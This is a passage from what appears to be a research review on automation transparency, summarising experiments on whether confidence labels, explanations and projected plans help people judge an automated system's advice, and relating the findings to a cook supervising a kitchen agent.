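The other 67 students also saw how confident the program was. They learned in training that it was right on 90 percent of the missions where it was "highly confident" and 60 percent of those where it was "somewhat confident". The labels were perfectly calibrated, but overall they did not make the students more accurate or faster, or reduce their workload.

The labels changed how readily the students accepted recommendations, but did not make them better at telling good ones from bad. When the program was highly confident, they accepted 91 percent of its correct recommendations and rejected 64 percent of its wrong ones. When it was only somewhat confident, the figures were 87 and 74 percent. With the simple display, they were right on about 86 percent of the missions where the program was highly confident, although they could have reached 90 percent by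 accepting every recommendation. Some of this gap may come from missions on which they ran out of time.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a similar result from a simulated task about avoiding collisions between ships, in which showing confidence estimates next to the aid's advice brought no benefit. A percentage beside "upper route" might likewise change how willing a cook is to follow the forecast without helping them identify wrong forecasts. But people in the vehicle task had enough information to check each recommendation, so they had less need of the labels. A cook usually cannot check a forecast before the agent moves, so they may gain more from knowing how reliable it is.

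### Separating the projection from everything else

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, came closer to testing the levels separately. They gave 142 students 120 missions each, half with recommendations and half without. One group saw no extra information. A second saw each vehicle's scores after the program had adjusted them for conditions on its route. A third also saw how much each condition had changed the scores. The researchers matched the third group's display to level 3 because it showed the projected effect of the conditions.

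| Extra information | Time for a correct decision | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 seconds | 51.3 |
| Final scores | 19.9 seconds | 59.3 |
| Final scores and the effect of each condition | 15.7 seconds | 52.9 |

People who saw only the final scores were the slowest, probably because they had to work out where the numbers came from. Adding the effect of each condition did not significantly improve their choices, but it saved them about four seconds, so more information can mean less work. When the program also recommended a vehicle, people with extra information of either kind chose correctly 91 percent of the time, about half a standard deviation better than people without it.

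The comparison does not isolate the effect of a projection, because both groups with extra information saw a predicted travel time that allowed for traffic. The fuller display added the steps of the calculation, which are closer to reasons than to expected outcomes. Every group could also see the vehicles' routes, so the experiment did not test the value of knowing where a vehicle will go.

Two other designs in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues come closer to separating the forecast from other information, but each has a weakness. In one, a robot announced what it saw and how it would turn, either with or without the words "in order to avoid a collision". Adding those words did not improve people's situation awareness, but anyone who heard that the robot was turning away from an obstacle could have guessed the reason.

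Two studies used the other, in which people supervised drones that displayed their own capabilities and changes to their flight paths. People's awareness improved and their workload fell. These displays are the nearest equivalent to drawing the agent's route in the ring kitchen, but they showed past, present and projected paths, so the projected path may not have caused the improvements.

### Agreeing more often with right and wrong advice

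*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined six experiments that used the vehicle task to test whether detailed displays make people too ready to agree with recommendations. On average, the detailed displays led people to accept more correct recommendations, decide faster, and report less workload and more trust. They did not help people reject wrong recommendations, and they made people more inclined to agree.

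Researchers calculate these tendencies from two numbers, the share $H$ of correct recommendations that people accept and the share $F$ of wrong ones that they accept:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, is high when people can tell right advice from wrong. Bias, $c$, is negative when they lean towards accepting advice. In the 2024 experiment, the group averages without confidence labels were $H = 0.85$ and $F = 0.28$ with the simple display, and $H = 0.91$ and $F = 0.27$ with the detailed one. From these averages, sensitivity rose from 1.62 with the simple display to 1.95 with the detailed one, and bias moved from −0.23 to −0.36.

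Here people accepted about the same share of wrong advice with either display, so a stronger bias towards agreeing does not necessarily mean accepting more wrong advice. Disappointingly, they found no more of the program's errors with the detailed display, although it gave them the means to do so. The outcome was worse in a 2021 vehicle study by Bhaskara and colleagues, where people with a more transparent display rejected fewer wrong recommendations.

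The displays may explain why errors are easy to miss. If the program overlooked rain, its graph lacked the symbol for rain but otherwise looked normal, and a green border could mark the wrong vehicle as the better one. A person had to compare the graph with the map to notice the omission. The flawed plans in the study by He and colleagues also looked as orderly as the good ones.

### More trust without more acceptance

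Many studies ask people how much they trust the system, partly because this is easier to measure than teamwork. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022) compared what people reported with what they did. Nineteen teams, each with two students and a scripted agent, studied past crime data for Denver and placed pins on a map to show where police resources should go. In each of eight six-minute rounds, the agent placed 12 pins, which either student could move.

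In half of the conditions, the agent justified each placement and showed whether its certainty was high or medium. In the other half, it gave no reason and listed its certainty as unknown. Students trusted the agent significantly more when it explained itself. But they left an average of only about a third of a pin more in place per round of 12 pins. This difference was not significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from almost no change to about 0.7 of a pin. The students did not think they had performed better either.

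The explanations also raised students' trust in their human partner, who had nothing to do with the explanations. This suggests that the trust ratings partly reflected how pleasant the collaboration felt. Leaving a pin in place is also an imperfect measure, because the student may agree with it or may be busy elsewhere.

The students wore caps that used infrared light to measure blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. When the agent explained its choices, activity was higher in a region associated with judging other people's intentions. When the agent didn't explain them, activity was higher in areas associated with mental effort, although the students reported no significant difference in mental demand. These patterns need confirmation, because only four of the 42 measurement points differed significantly in the main analysis of oxygen-rich blood, and about two would be expected to differ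 by chance.

Even if trust did change people's actions, it would help only when the advice was good enough. Suppose a person chooses between two options, and extra trust makes them accept all recommendations more often by an amount $a$, whether the advice is right or wrong. If a share $r$ of the recommendations is correct, their accuracy changes by

$$a\,r - a\,(1-r) = a\,(2r-1)$$

When $a$ is ten percentage points, accuracy rises by five points if the advice is right 75 percent of the time, but falls by two if it is right only 40 percent of the time. More trust is therefore good only if the system is reliable. Chen and colleagues made the same point in 2014, when they wrote that a transparent display should reduce trust in a system that people can see is unreliable.

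### What designers have tried

One remedy is to show details only when people ask for them, since someone who has chosen to see the program's reasoning might read it more carefully. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in 2025 with groups of 73 and 88 students. People did not use the advice more accurately than with a fixed display. They asked for the detailed display on about 41 percent of missions, and more often when a mission looked difficult, but almost a quarter of the second group never asked for it. The first group also found it more demanding to choose the display for each mission.

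The second group's results also suggest that people need practice to benefit from detailed displays. In the first 50 missions, people with the fixed detailed display did no better than people with the simple one. By the last 50, they were better at telling right advice from wrong and decided faster. A short experiment could miss a benefit that would appear after a few hours of work.

Reminding people to be careful has not worked so far. In the experiment described in *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, people whose trust was inappropriate received a message telling them to take their time and check the display, but they did not use the advice more accurately.

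Leaving out the recommendation, so that people have to think for themselves, can also make their decisions slower and less accurate. Gegoff and colleagues found that people without recommendations were slightly better at noticing inaccurate information (94 percent versus 93), but they chose the right vehicle on 85 percent of missions instead of 89 and took over a second longer for each correct decision.

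Giving people some of the information before the task looks more promising. In the ship experiments, people who learned from the instructions which features of a situation the aid considered were more likely to follow its advice and performed better. The instructions took no attention away from the task. Similarly, a cook could learn beforehand that the agent chooses its route based on where the dishes are, and then need only a short live forecast.

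The right amount of detail may also differ between people. According to *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), detailed displays improved accuracy for people who were better at controlling their attention, but not for those who were worse at it. A cook under time pressure may be closer to the second group, even if they control their attention well in a quiet laboratory.

### From true plans to uncertain forecasts

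In most of these experiments, the systems were scripted or simulated and accurately displayed what they intended to do. In the vehicle task, the recommendation could be wrong, but the routes on the map did not change. In the crime-mapping task, the agent's pin was already in place when the agent gave its reasons. People had to judge whether a proposal was good, but never whether the system would do what it had announced.

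A predictor of a trained agent adds this second doubt. If the agent could truthfully state its plan, any mistake in the plan would be real. But when mistakes are rare, most of a predictor's warnings about them can be false, as with the collision warnings discussed earlier. A supervisor who acted on every warning would then mostly interrupt the agent when it was about to do the right thing.

People in the vehicle experiments could check the program's recommendations against the map, but they still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong ones. A cook in the ring kitchen has no such check, so they may catch fewer wrong forecasts or learn to ignore the display after a few bad ones.

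The findings about demands on attention apply more directly here, because a message takes as long to read whether or not it is true. An extra four seconds is a modest delay for someone choosing a vehicle, but in the games run by Wang and colleagues, a soup cooks in four seconds.
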